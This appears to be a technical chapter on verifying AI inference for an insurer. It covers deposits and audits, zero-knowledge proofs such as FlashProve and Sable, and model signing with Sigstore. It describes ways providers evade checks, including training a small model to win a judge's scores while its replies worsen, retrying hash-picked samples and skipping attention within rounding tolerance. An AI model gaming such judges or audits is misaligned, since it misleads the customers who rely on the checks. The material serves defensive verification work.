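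The ten-cent figure assumes that every audit of a cheater succeeds. If the audit checks a single random path and the provider has altered one neuron out of 4,096, the deposit has to exceed $410. The figure also counts only the saving in computing costs. If someone would pay $5,000 to change what a claims letter says, the deposit would have to exceed $500,000.

The required deposit also depends on how many requests it covers. A provider that cheats on 10,000 letters before the first audit result arrives has saved $10. It will almost certainly be caught, but it can lose its deposit only once, so the deposit has to be more than $10. A longer challenge period calls for a larger deposit, since more requests are covered at once.

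An anonymous participant caught cheating can register again under a new name, so it can lose only its deposit, while a known company also loses customers and may face a lawsuit. In VeriLLM, Wang and colleagues' protocol for networks of untrusted machines, participants who leave have to wait to get their deposits back, so nobody can cheat and withdraw the money before an audit finishes.

Collusion lowers the effective audit rate. If half of all audits go to checkers who collude with the provider and approve everything, the deposit has to double to deter cheating equally well. Using panels of checkers helps, but if 30% of a network's checkers are dishonest and the system draws five at random, the dishonest ones still have a majority in about 16% of panels.

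VeriLLM deals with this through its single appeal to a larger panel. By Wang and colleagues' formula, if 70% of checkers are honest, a second panel of 59 gives the right verdict at least 99% of the time. Their example payments make appeals worthwhile only for honest providers. An accepted provider earns 6 units and a rejected one loses 2. Appealing costs 8, which the provider gets back if it wins, so it ends up with either 6 or −10. If its chance of winning is *q*, appealing is better than accepting the verdict when

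$$6q - 10(1-q) > -2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A wrongly rejected provider will appeal because it will almost certainly win, while a cheater won't appeal. Appeals help less when a dishonest panel approves a bad reply, because the provider has no reason to complain. An outvoted checker can also demand a second panel, but the example doesn't include the cost of doing so.

Some designs don't check the computation and instead pay the provider if a small judging model rates the reply highly. This can reward worse replies. Chan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model to score well with such a judge. Over 1,000 questions, the judge gave it 0.89, almost as high as the 0.91 it gave the genuine 70-billion-weight model, but human evaluation gave the small model 0.52 and the genuine one 0.88. Without this training, the same small model scored 0.65 in the human evaluation,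 so training it for the judge's score had made its replies worse.

### Checkers who don't check

If 99% of replies are honest, a checker that approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time and earns the same as one that does the work. This is the verifier's dilemma, and it gets worse as the network becomes more honest. VeriLLM uses commitments to make the checkers prove that they worked:

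1. Each checker runs the finished text through its part of the model and publishes a Merkle root of its own hidden state.
2. It then receives the provider's hidden states, compares them with its own and publishes a sealed verdict.
3. A random draw that anyone can verify picks some positions in the hidden state.
4. Each checker unseals its verdict and opens its own values at those positions. A program on a blockchain compares them with the provider's values, allowing for rounding.
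5. Checkers whose values don't match lose part of their deposits.

A lazy checker has to publish its root before it sees the provider's values, so it can't copy them. If its invented values fail at 10% of positions, checking 44 random positions reduces its chance of passing to below 1%. The method doesn't stop one owner from doing the work once and submitting the result under several names.

Wang and colleagues tested VeriLLM on ten machines with a 7-billion-weight model, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply. They report the overhead of checking as about 1% of inference, and in one place as 0.78%. But in their timings, inference took 1,278 milliseconds, the checkers' pass 33 and the blockchain steps 15, so checking made up 3.5% of the total delay. The lower figure probably counts only hashing and signing. Each extra checker repeats the 33 milliseconds of GPU work, even if all the checkers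 run at the same time.

The blockchain fees are the bigger problem, at about $0.0032 per request. At Chan and colleagues' price for a model of similar size, the 640 tokens in the test would cost about $0.00006, so the fees were about 50 times the cost of the inference. Recording every request this way is uneconomical for ordinary replies, though auditing a small sample might be worthwhile.

VeriLLM detected at least 99.8% of simulated attacks, including running the model at lower precision and cutting replies short, and penalised the cheater within three seconds. Its chosen thresholds also flagged 1.9% of honest runs. With a $0.10 deposit and 1% audits, these false alarms would cost an honest provider $0.00002 per request on average, before any appeal. With a $10 deposit they would cost $0.0019, nearly twice what a cheater saves. A network therefore can't rely on very large deposits for security,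 because they would drive away honest providers.

### Attestation first, disputes later

Optimistic TEE-Rollups, by Chan and colleagues, uses hardware attestation to avoid the seven-day wait. The chip's signed report includes hashes of the prompt and the reply, and the user can act on the reply after about half a second. In case the chip's protection has been broken, anyone can still rerun the request and start a dispute. The system also occasionally makes the provider produce a zero-knowledge proof for a randomly chosen reply. The program still has to check the weights, as Tinfoil's does.

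Chan and colleagues report an average delay of 0.8 seconds at a 1% spot-check rate and a cost of $0.07 per query. Both figures come from simulations, and neither seems to include the spot checks. They estimate that a zero-knowledge proof for a 7-billion-weight model takes over 1,200 seconds, so proving 1% of replies would add over 12 seconds to the average. Users don't have to wait for the proof, so 0.8 seconds may be a fair estimate of the delay they would notice, but the result isn't final at that point. The $0.07 covers only publishing the data ($0.05) and checking the signature ($0.02). Checking a zero-knowledge proof on the blockchain costs $45 by their estimate, which would add $0.45 per query at a 1% rate.

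The paper's pseudocode is cheaper because it selects 1% of *batches* and requires a proof of one reply in each. With 100 replies per batch, checking proofs then costs less than half a cent per query on average, but the chance that any given reply is spot-checked falls from 1% to 0.01%. If nobody reruns the requests, deterring a provider that saves $0.001 by cheating would then take a deposit of more than $10, not $0.10.

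## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider that proves every reply needs no deposit, and the insurer needs no referee, no GPU and no copy of the weights. But the proofs take the provider extra computing time. At the 1,200 seconds per proof that Chan and colleagues assume, proving every reply would be impractical. By November 2026, the fastest published system could prove text from a far larger model at about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. Proving still takes dozens of times as much computation as running the model, and the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one most servers perform.

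Most of this work aims to produce a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and sent as a single message. Anyone who has the proof can check it years later without contacting the provider.

### Turning a reply into arithmetic

The provider has to prove that the reply *y* equals *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*) without showing the weights *W*. The usual method goes like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, once per model.
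2. It converts the model into a version that computes only with whole numbers, so that every operation has exactly one right answer.
3. It runs this version on the prompt and reply, and commits to the intermediate values.
4. It proves the matrix products, which make up most of the work, with random checks.
5. It proves everything else, such as rounding and the conversion of scores into probabilities, by showing that each input and output appears together in a fixed table.
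6. It ties down both ends. The values entering the first layer have to match the prompt, and the tokens of the reply have to follow from the final scores.

The whole numbers in step 2 wrap around to zero at a large prime *p*, as the hours on a clock do. Solberg uses *p* = 2,130,706,433, which fits into the 32-bit units that a GPU handles quickly. A dishonest provider could use the wraparound to prove false results. With *p* = 17, for example, 20 becomes 3, so the provider could "prove" that 5 × 4 = 3. Solberg therefore attaches limits to every equation to keep both sides below *p*. The limits must be set carefully because a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach a quarter of *p*. Earlier systems such as zkLLM used primes so large that no intermediate value could reach them, but arithmetic with such numbers is slower.

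Converting the model to whole numbers changes it slightly. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of Wikipedia text. For two newer models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge exam and a set of school maths problems. The insurer would probably never notice the difference in a claims letter, but it should run its month of tests on the integer version, since that is the one the proof covers.

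### Checking a matrix product

In 1977 Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without redoing the multiplication. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The provider claims that *AB* = *C*. The verifier picks a random vector, say (2, 3), and multiplies both sides by it:

$$B\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}28\\38\end{pmatrix},\qquad A\begin{pmatrix}28\\38\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}104\\236\end{pmatrix},\qquad C\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}104\\236\end{pmatrix}.$$

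The results agree, so the claim passes. If the provider had put 51 in the bottom right corner instead of 50, the last vector would have been (104, 239), and the check would have failed.

The verifier has to pick the vector after it receives *C*, because a provider that knew the vector in advance could prepare a false answer that passes. For example, a false answer with the top row (22, 20) also gives 22 × 2 + 20 × 3 = 104. If the verifier draws each entry of the vector at random from *p* possible values, a false answer passes with probability at most 1/*p*, about one in two billion.

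The check takes more multiplications than recomputing the product for 2×2 matrices (12 against 8), but far fewer for 4,096×4,096 matrices (about 50 million against 69 billion).

### From Freivalds to sumcheck

Freivalds' verifier needs all three matrices, but the customer of a closed model can't have the weights. Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that an auditor with only a commitment to the weights cannot multiply them by a random vector. Sumcheck, a protocol from 1992, avoids this problem by applying randomness to the rows as well as the columns, which reduces the whole product to one number, and then requiring the prover to justify that number.

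First, write each matrix as a formula that gives its entries when the row and column numbers are 0 or 1, but also accepts other numbers. For the matrices above, with *s* for the row of *A*, *u* for the column of *B* and *t* for the index they share,

$$A(s,t)=1+2s+t,\qquad B(t,u)=5+2t+u,\qquad C(s,u)=19+24s+3u+4su.$$

If *C* is the true product, then for every *s* and *u*, including values that match no row or column,

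$$C(s,u)=A(s,0)\,B(0,u)+A(s,1)\,B(1,u).$$

The protocol then goes like this:

1. The verifier picks *s* = 2 and *u* = 3 at random. The formula for *C* gives 100.
2. The prover has to show that the right-hand side is also 100. It sends the polynomial *g*(*t*) = *A*(2, *t*) *B*(*t*, 3) = (5 + *t*)(8 + 2*t*) = 40 + 18*t* + 2*t*².
3. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. It picks *t* = 4 at random and computes *g*(4) = 144.
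5. The prover supplies *A*(2, 4) = 9 and *B*(4, 3) = 16, with evidence that these two values are right. Their product is 144, so the claim passes.

With 51 in the corner, the formula for *C* would give 106. The prover would then have to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, and the true polynomial's values don't. The prover might send 40 + 24*t* + 2*t*², which equals 168 at *t* = 4, but 9 × 16 is still 144. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two points, so a random *t* will almost certainly reveal the false claim.

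The verifier's work grows very slowly as the matrices get larger. When the shared index runs over 4,096 values, the prover and verifier repeat steps 2 to 4 twelve times, halving the number of terms in the sum each time, and the verifier still needs only one value from each matrix at the end.

Proving those two values links the layers. Suppose *B* holds weights and *A* holds the previous layer's output. The prover opens the weight commitment to show that *B*'s value, 16, is correct. *A*'s value, 9, becomes a new claim about the previous layer, which another sumcheck proves in the same way. The proof therefore runs backwards through the model, from the reply to the prompt, where the verifier can compute the last value itself.

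With the Fiat–Shamir technique, the prover computes the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the verifier doesn't have to be online to pick them. A dishonest prover could keep changing its commitments until it draws numbers that let it cheat, as in the attack that defeats the random-path check. But Solberg puts the chance of success on each draw at about 2⁻¹⁰³, which makes retrying impractical.

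The 16 in the example reveals something about the weights, and a zero-knowledge system has to hide such values with random masks. Solberg's system, Sable, omits the masking, and Solberg estimates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

### Proving everything else with tables

Sums and products cannot easily express a step like "turn negative numbers into zero". The prover can instead list every permitted input-output pair in a table and show that each pair it used is in the table.

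Take a tiny table for this function, with inputs from −1 to 2. Its rows are −1 → 0, 0 → 0, 1 → 1 and 2 → 2. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 10, and packs each pair into one number, input + 10 × output, so the rows become −1, 0, 11 and 22. Suppose the model applied the function three times, to 2, −1 and 2 again. The prover commits to how often it used each row, which is twice for 22 and once for −1. The verifier then picks another random number, say 32, and both sides have to add up to the same total:

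$$\frac{1}{32-22}+\frac{1}{32+1}+\frac{1}{32-22}=\frac{2}{32-22}+\frac{1}{32+1}.$$

The left side has one term for each use of the function, and the right side has one for each row of the table. If the provider claims that the function turns 2 into 1, the left side gains the term 1/20 for 12. The table has no row 12, and the prover fixed its counts before it knew the random number, so the two sides will almost certainly differ.

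Sable proves its rounding steps and other functions with a single table of about 67 million rows. Running 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B takes about 700 billion lookups, enough for a count to reach *p*, where it wraps around to zero. A false entry that appears exactly *p* times would therefore add nothing to the total. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into groups smaller than *p* and proving each group's counts separately.

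### The fall in proving time

In 2024 zkLLM proved runs of language models with up to 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes each. A year later zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) extended proofs to every token of a model's reply. Others, including Lim and Yong, have since built on its code.

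Proving inference remained slow for large models. According to Infobae, VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, proves 1,000 tokens of the same model in about nine seconds, more than 5,000 times faster.

### How FlashProve works

Researchers at Anthropic, MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the cryptography company StarkWare built FlashProve and described it in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). In the offline phase, the provider commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, and the customer downloads it once as a 6.5-megabyte file. In the online phase, the provider's GPU produces a proof of about 19 megabytes for each request. The customer checks the proof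 against the commitment, which takes 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor.

The commitment must also hide the weights, so it can be used for only a limited number of proofs. Each proof reveals a few more positions in the committed data, and revealing too many would begin to expose the weights. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The limit matters little in practice, because a single GPU would need nearly five years to reach it.

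Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three choices. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, and the prover's work grows with the smaller number. The prover handles finished requests in batches, reading each text in one pass. It also keeps the weights in the server's main memory and copies them to the GPU in pieces, so one H100 with 80 gigabytes is enough, although the server needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, adds that each proof contains about 2,000 runs of sumcheck and that its security depends on a hash function that should withstand quantum computers.

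The headline speed of 110 tokens per second is for batches of 24 requests, and a batch takes about 225 seconds. A single request takes about a minute, at 17 tokens per second. The insurer therefore waits one to four minutes for a proof. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that a tampered reply can arrive before anyone detects the problem, because the provider generates the proof afterwards. This is a weakness for a chatbot, but the insurer could hold each letter until its proof passes.

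### What the proofs cost

At 110 tokens per second, proving a billion tokens would take about 2,500 GPU-hours. Anthropic's team found that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the same model with vLLM on eight H100s. By that ratio, ordinary serving software would process the billion tokens in roughly 30 GPU-hours. The proofs would take up 18 terabytes.

The comparison is a little unfair to FlashProve because, as Ticong notes, the vLLM figure is for processing prompts, which a server does much faster than generating text. If generating text takes three to five times as long as processing it, as Karvonen and colleagues found, proving a reply takes perhaps 15 to 30 times as much GPU time as generating it.

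The insurer could afford this. If each prompt and its draft together fill the 1,024 tokens FlashProve allows, proving 10,000 letters would take about 26 GPU-hours. At about $2.50 per GPU-hour, roughly the rate behind Solberg's own cost estimates, that would cost $64, or less than a cent per letter. A check takes 21 seconds on one thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads, so checking many proofs is much faster with one thread per proof. A 24-core computer with enough memory could check all 10,000 in about two and a half hours.

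A large provider can't prove every reply, because that would multiply its need for GPUs. It could charge the customers who want proofs, or prove a random sample of replies, using the same sampling arithmetic as for recomputation.

### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, so a long claims letter with the relevant policy terms attached would not fit. It works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture, so a provider that uses it cannot keep its model's structure secret. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights, and the prototype does nothing to prevent this.

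The proof covers an integer version of the model that always takes the highest-scoring token, so a provider that samples tokens randomly, for example at temperature 1, cannot prove its replies this way. Solberg also points out that the proof still passes if a provider cuts a reply short, because the shorter text is also a valid output.

By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows the 1,024-token window. The prover can also check every token of a finished reply at about the same speed, because a single pass over the text gives the scores at every position. However, the proof uses integer arithmetic, and replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic may not match the integer model's choices. Anthropic's team compared 192 such replies with those choices, without making full proofs. Ticong reports that none of the replies matched the integer model's top token at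 every position.

Solberg cites disagreement rates between the two versions of 6.8% on one set of test text and 9.4% on another. If disagreements occurred independently at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match at every position. All 192 replies came from the genuine model, so the insurer cannot infer anything about cheating from a failure to match.

A provider can serve the integer version, so that the reply and the proof come from the same computation. Nobody has published scores for FlashProve's integer model on exams or other tasks, so customers would have to test it themselves. Alternatively, the provider can use a looser rule that lets the reply depart from the top token by a limited amount. Honest floating-point replies can then pass, but a reply from another source might also pass if its tokens score high enough under the committed model. Token-DiFR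 without a seed gives roughly the same evidence, but it requires the customer to have the weights.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the team wanted stronger assurance because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. By 杨's count, Lean makes up about 95% of the code repository.

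The Lean proofs establish the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. The team also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow, so customers are supposed to use a faster C++ verifier, which no theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ verifier is correct but does not rule out a bug that only a carefully constructed false proof can trigger.

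Help Net Security reports that FlashProve exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that Anthropic doesn't promise they match. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to read the definitions and decide whether they describe the intended system. The repository includes an interactive visualiser to help with this.

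The prover, the program that generates the proofs, has no formal guarantees. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, so the customer is safe from false claims. But the prover also applies the masks that hide the provider's weights, and a mistake there could leak them without anyone noticing.

A provider that wanted to use FlashProve would also have to maintain the code itself. The licence allows free use, but the authors call the code a research artifact and don't maintain it. Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to add FlashProve to its commercial services.

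### Four alternatives

The table compares FlashProve with four other systems. The speeds come from different models and different GPUs, so small gaps between them mean little.

| System | Largest test | Arithmetic it proves | Speed | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400-billion-weight model, 1,024 tokens | Integers, 4-bit weights | 110 tokens per second | Public, unmaintained |
| Attestable | A different model from FlashProve's | — | 53–77 tokens per second | Unpublished |
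| Sable | 32-billion-weight model, 16,384 tokens | Integers, 8-bit products | 41–65 tokens per second | Public |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70-billion-weight model, 5 of 163 pieces proved | Integers | 1,259 seconds per proof | Prototype on DeepProve's code |
| FlashProve-Next | 4-billion-weight model, or 30 billion in a narrower test; sampled blocks | Native floating point | 450 seconds per proof for a 0.6-billion-weight model | Public |

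The figures from Attestable, a company, are the hardest to assess. According to Infobae, Attestable measured its speed on a different model and hasn't released its code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

Sable proves more about each reply than FlashProve does. A Sable proof covers every token the model generated, the stopping rule, and the random draw at any temperature, with a seed that comes from the client's nonce. Sable handled up to 16,384 tokens. At that length, about half of the work goes into attention, the part of the model that compares each token with all earlier ones. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

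Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. They are also large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes, and a single processor core needs 19 to 56 seconds to check one. Solberg presents Sable as a tool for auditors of open models and hopes to shrink the proofs later by proving that the verifier accepted them. Neither weakness matters much to the insurer, whose model is public. Sable would also let the insurer's customers check the commitment themselves, because it is a plain Merkle root that anyone can recompute from the developer's release. FlashProve mixes random values into its commitment, so a customer can't compute it from a published file.

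That difference matters because, as Lim and Yong write, a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". A valid proof ties a reply to the committed weights but doesn't show that those weights are the advertised model.

Lim and Yong save time by proving only part of the computation. Their system cuts the model into pieces, commits to the values that pass between them, and then proves the first piece, the last piece and a few of the others chosen at random. For Llama-2-70B, it proved five of 163 pieces in about 21 minutes on a server with 2 terabytes of memory and no GPU, and the proof was 4.3 mebibytes. If the provider falsified only one of the 161 middle pieces, the three random picks would catch it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. Catching such a provider with 95% probability would take 160 separate audits of the same corruption.

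Hashing can't supply the random choice either, because the provider could retry until the hash selects only honest pieces. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Even if half of the 161 pieces were false, three picks would miss them all about one time in eight, so the provider would need only about eight attempts. Lim and Yong therefore want the auditor or a public source of randomness to choose the pieces after the provider registers its commitment.

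Converting a model to integers can also break it. In their early tests on a small model, the software stored the hidden state in 12 bits per number, and the model produced nonsense. With about 24 bits, its top token matched the floating-point version's at 84.8–84.9% of more than 330,000 positions. A proof would have passed in both cases, because it shows only that the integer model was run correctly.

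Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the conversion. Despite the name, it is an independent researcher's project, not Anthropic's. The server runs in floating point with its normal batching and random sampling, while small software additions record the values that pass between parts of the model. Afterwards, the prover commits to these records and proves a random selection of blocks. For each block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the rounding error the chip could have made. Each check starts from recorded values, so errors don't accumulate from layer to layer as they do between two complete runs. In calibration tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed matrix blocks failed.

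Song also argues that integer systems can leak information when they fail to produce a proof. They sometimes can't prove an honest floating-point reply because it differs from the integer version, and whether this happens depends on hidden values inside the model. Someone who sends enough requests and watches which proofs fail could learn about those values.

Song can safely let a hash choose the blocks because the sample is much larger. If half of the computation is wrong, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts still has less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing even once. The default settings use 105 checks in each of three groups, 315 in total. Lowering the tolerated share of wrong computation from just under a half to a tenth raises the total to 2,073 checks and multiplies the proving work by 6.6.

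The tests so far are much smaller than FlashProve's. The 450-second proof was for a model with 0.6 billion weights. It used a weaker setting, which lets a false claim pass about once in a million times and takes its random seed from outside. The proof was only 8 mebibytes, and a processor checked it in about 10 milliseconds, far faster than any of the integer systems. Song hasn't yet finished proving that this fastest version hides the weights. The same prover ran on a model with 4 billion weights in a development setting, and on one with 30 billion in a narrower test where the weights it checked were public.

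Tolerating rounding error also allows a kind of cheating that the integer systems rule out. A provider can skip attention to tokens that barely affect the result, because the change is no larger than normal rounding error. Song found that if the proof checks only the outputs of attention, this could save 12–15% of the work on a 4-billion-weight model with about 4,000 tokens of context, and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000. Checking one more intermediate value lowers the savings to 6–8% and 19–37%.

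## Signed records of model files and training runs

A zero-knowledge proof can tie a claims letter to a commitment to a model's weights, but the insurer still has to find out whose weights they are. The usual evidence is a record that the developer has signed. Signing one file takes a hash and a key, but a large model is a directory containing weights split into files called shards, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and configuration files. The repository for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion weights, takes up 2,276 gigabytes.

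### Signing a model made of many files

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a developer signs each file separately, someone could combine genuine files from different releases. Every signature would pass, although nobody had released or tested that combination. A single hash over the whole model prevents this, but the developer then has to rehash everything after changing one line of a configuration file.

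OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) uses a signed list instead. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published the format in June 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's directory.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest.
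3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature, with whatever a verifier needs to check them, as a small separate file next to the model.
5. After downloading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the manifest.

In Red Hat's worked example, a small open model from IBM passes this check, then fails it after someone deletes a configuration file, even though the weights are intact.

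Because the manifest holds a hash for each file, users can check only the files they need. That helps when a repository offers the same weights in several formats, as noted in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a group of companies that publishes security guidance. CoSAI recommends checking again just before the model loads, because someone could alter the files after the download. Tinfoil goes further and checks every read from disk.

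The manifest can also have a root hash, a single value that can identify the model in other documents. The insurer can't directly compare it with the value that a Tinfoil server reports, because Tinfoil computes its root differently. To connect the developer's signature to the server's report, someone has to compute both values from the same files.

### Keys that last ten minutes

Whoever steals a signing key can sign malicious files until the owner notices, and a key that lasts for years gives thieves plenty of time. OMS works with ordinary long-lived keys, but its developers recommend Sigstore, an open-source signing service whose keys last only minutes. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, set out the steps:

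1. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives an identity token.
2. The signing program generates a new pair of keys.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the developer's identity. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest. After that, nobody needs the secret key again.
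5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log, and gets back a proof that the log contains them.

Most people download a model long after its signing certificate has expired. They can still rely on the signature, because its entry in the Rekor log shows that it existed while the certificate was valid. Rekor stores its entries in an append-only Merkle tree, so the proof that an entry is in the log is short.

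The log also helps expose misuse. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that an employee who secretly signs a model in their company's name leaves a public entry. This deters misuse only if the company monitors the log. The log is modeled on Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for website certificates prompted by the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a certificate issuer.

Sigstore suggests giving the automated training job its own identity, so that the job, rather than a person, can sign the weights as soon as training finishes. CoSAI also favours early signing, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and their release.

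With Sigstore, security depends on the signer's login instead of a long-lived key. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a site like Hugging Face could act as the identity provider, making signing almost effortless. But they also mention that researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. If the site also verified signers' identities, a thief who took over an account might be able to sign a malicious model as well as upload it. A separate login at another company would at least force the thief to break into two accounts.

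*No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes a bug in how Sigstore's software handled certain keys and timestamps. With one stolen identity token, an attacker could have produced valid signatures indefinitely instead of for only ten minutes. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the bug.

### What signing costs

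Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. Their software cuts large files into 1-gigabyte chunks *C*₁ to *Cₙ*, hashes the chunks in parallel and then hashes the list of results:

$$h = H\big(H(C_1)\,\|\,H(C_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(C_n)\big),$$

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. A verifier has to use the same chunk size, or it will get a different hash for the same file.

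| Model | Repository size | Hashing | Hashing and signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.05 s | 1.48 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 167 s | 168 s |
| Falcon 180B | 334 GB | 266 s | 267 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 1,940.6 s | 1,941.2 s |

The 70B repository is about nine times as large as the 8B one but took 160 times as long. The smaller one fits in the server's memory, where the operating system can keep a copy, while most of the larger one has to be read from disk. Disk speed is therefore the limit for large models, and a faster hash function would hardly help. The signature itself adds about half a second, most of it spent waiting for Rekor.

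Verifying the signature takes about 6 milliseconds and works offline, but the user also has to hash the files, which would take around half an hour for the largest model on a similar machine. That delay is negligible for a company that downloads a model once and serves it for months.

Signing every checkpoint during training adds time to each save. Saving a 1-terabyte file took 4,151 seconds and hashing it took another 800, so signing made the save about 19% longer. The signatures let a training job that restarts after a crash confirm that nobody has replaced its last checkpoint. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, mentions a case in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) where interns sabotaged a colleague's training by tampering with a checkpoint.

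### Whose signature, and which version

A valid signature doesn't by itself show that a model came from the publisher the user expects, because anyone can sign a copy. Several Hugging Face accounts offer copies of Llama, and Maruseac says some belong to researchers who deliberately posted malicious versions to show that a familiar name proves nothing. Each account could add a valid signature to its copy. The user therefore has to tell the software whose signature to expect, and the OMS command for checking Sigstore signatures takes that identity as an input. A "verified" badge on a download page doesn't replace this check, because the user still has to read the name beside it.

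An attacker can also remove the signature file, and a user who never expected one won't notice. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record a missing signature as an open risk. A valid signature doesn't show that a model is current, either. A site could keep serving an old, validly signed version after the developer has withdrawn it because of a serious fault.

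### A record of the training run

A hash shows that a file's bytes haven't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that they were ever the right bytes (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). To judge whether they were, the insurer needs to know how the developer made the file.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a signed claim about training should contain. It's a four-page position paper without experiments, but the list is specific enough to try out. Suppose the insurer hires a contractor to fine-tune its approved model on 40,000 old claims letters. The contractor's record might look like this, with shortened hashes:

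| Field | What it contains | Contractor's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Names, versions and hashes of datasets, and how the run sampled them | claims-letters, version 3, e0b5…3f61, every letter used twice |
| Code | Training scripts, configuration and their exact version | 9f2a…77c0 |
| Environment | Library versions and a hash of the software image | 5d13…a8e2 |
| Settings | Optimiser, learning rate, batch size and random seeds, as a hash | c4f9…0b16 |
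| Hardware | Type of chip and driver versions, as a hash | 82ae…d530 |
| Run | Start and end times, hash of the log, hash of the finished weights | 3 September 2026, 09:10–15:42; log 1b7d…e945; weights 7c1e…9a04 |
| Parent | Root hash of the starting weights | 41d8…be27 |

The parent row is an addition, because Tan and colleagues do not include a separate field for the starting weights, although a fine-tuned model inherits most of its abilities and faults from them. They hash the settings and hardware details, which keeps these private but lets an auditor check later that they haven't changed. Outsiders could still guess common settings, so a contractor who wants to keep them private should add a secret random value before hashing.

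The insurer can check the record like this:

1. **Signer.** Its software checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and confirms that they belong to the contractor's training job.
2. **Weights.** It hashes the delivered model and gets 7c1e…9a04, so the record is about this model and not some other one.
3. **Parent.** It computes the root hash of the open model it approved and gets 41d8…be27. The original developer's signature covers the same files.
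4. **Data.** It hashes its own copy of the letters and gets e0b5…3f61.
5. **Code.** An engineer fetches version 9f2a…77c0 and reads it, looking for anything that brings in other data.
6. **Rules.** The software checks the environment for libraries with known security holes and the parent's licence for terms the insurer can't accept.

Tan and colleagues want an automatic gate to run such checks before a model enters a company's systems. The gate lets the model in, blocks it, or quarantines it until a person reviews it. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code while it loads. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and records what is missing.

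Such a gate can also enforce rules unrelated to tampering. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that rejected a correctly signed model because of its licence.

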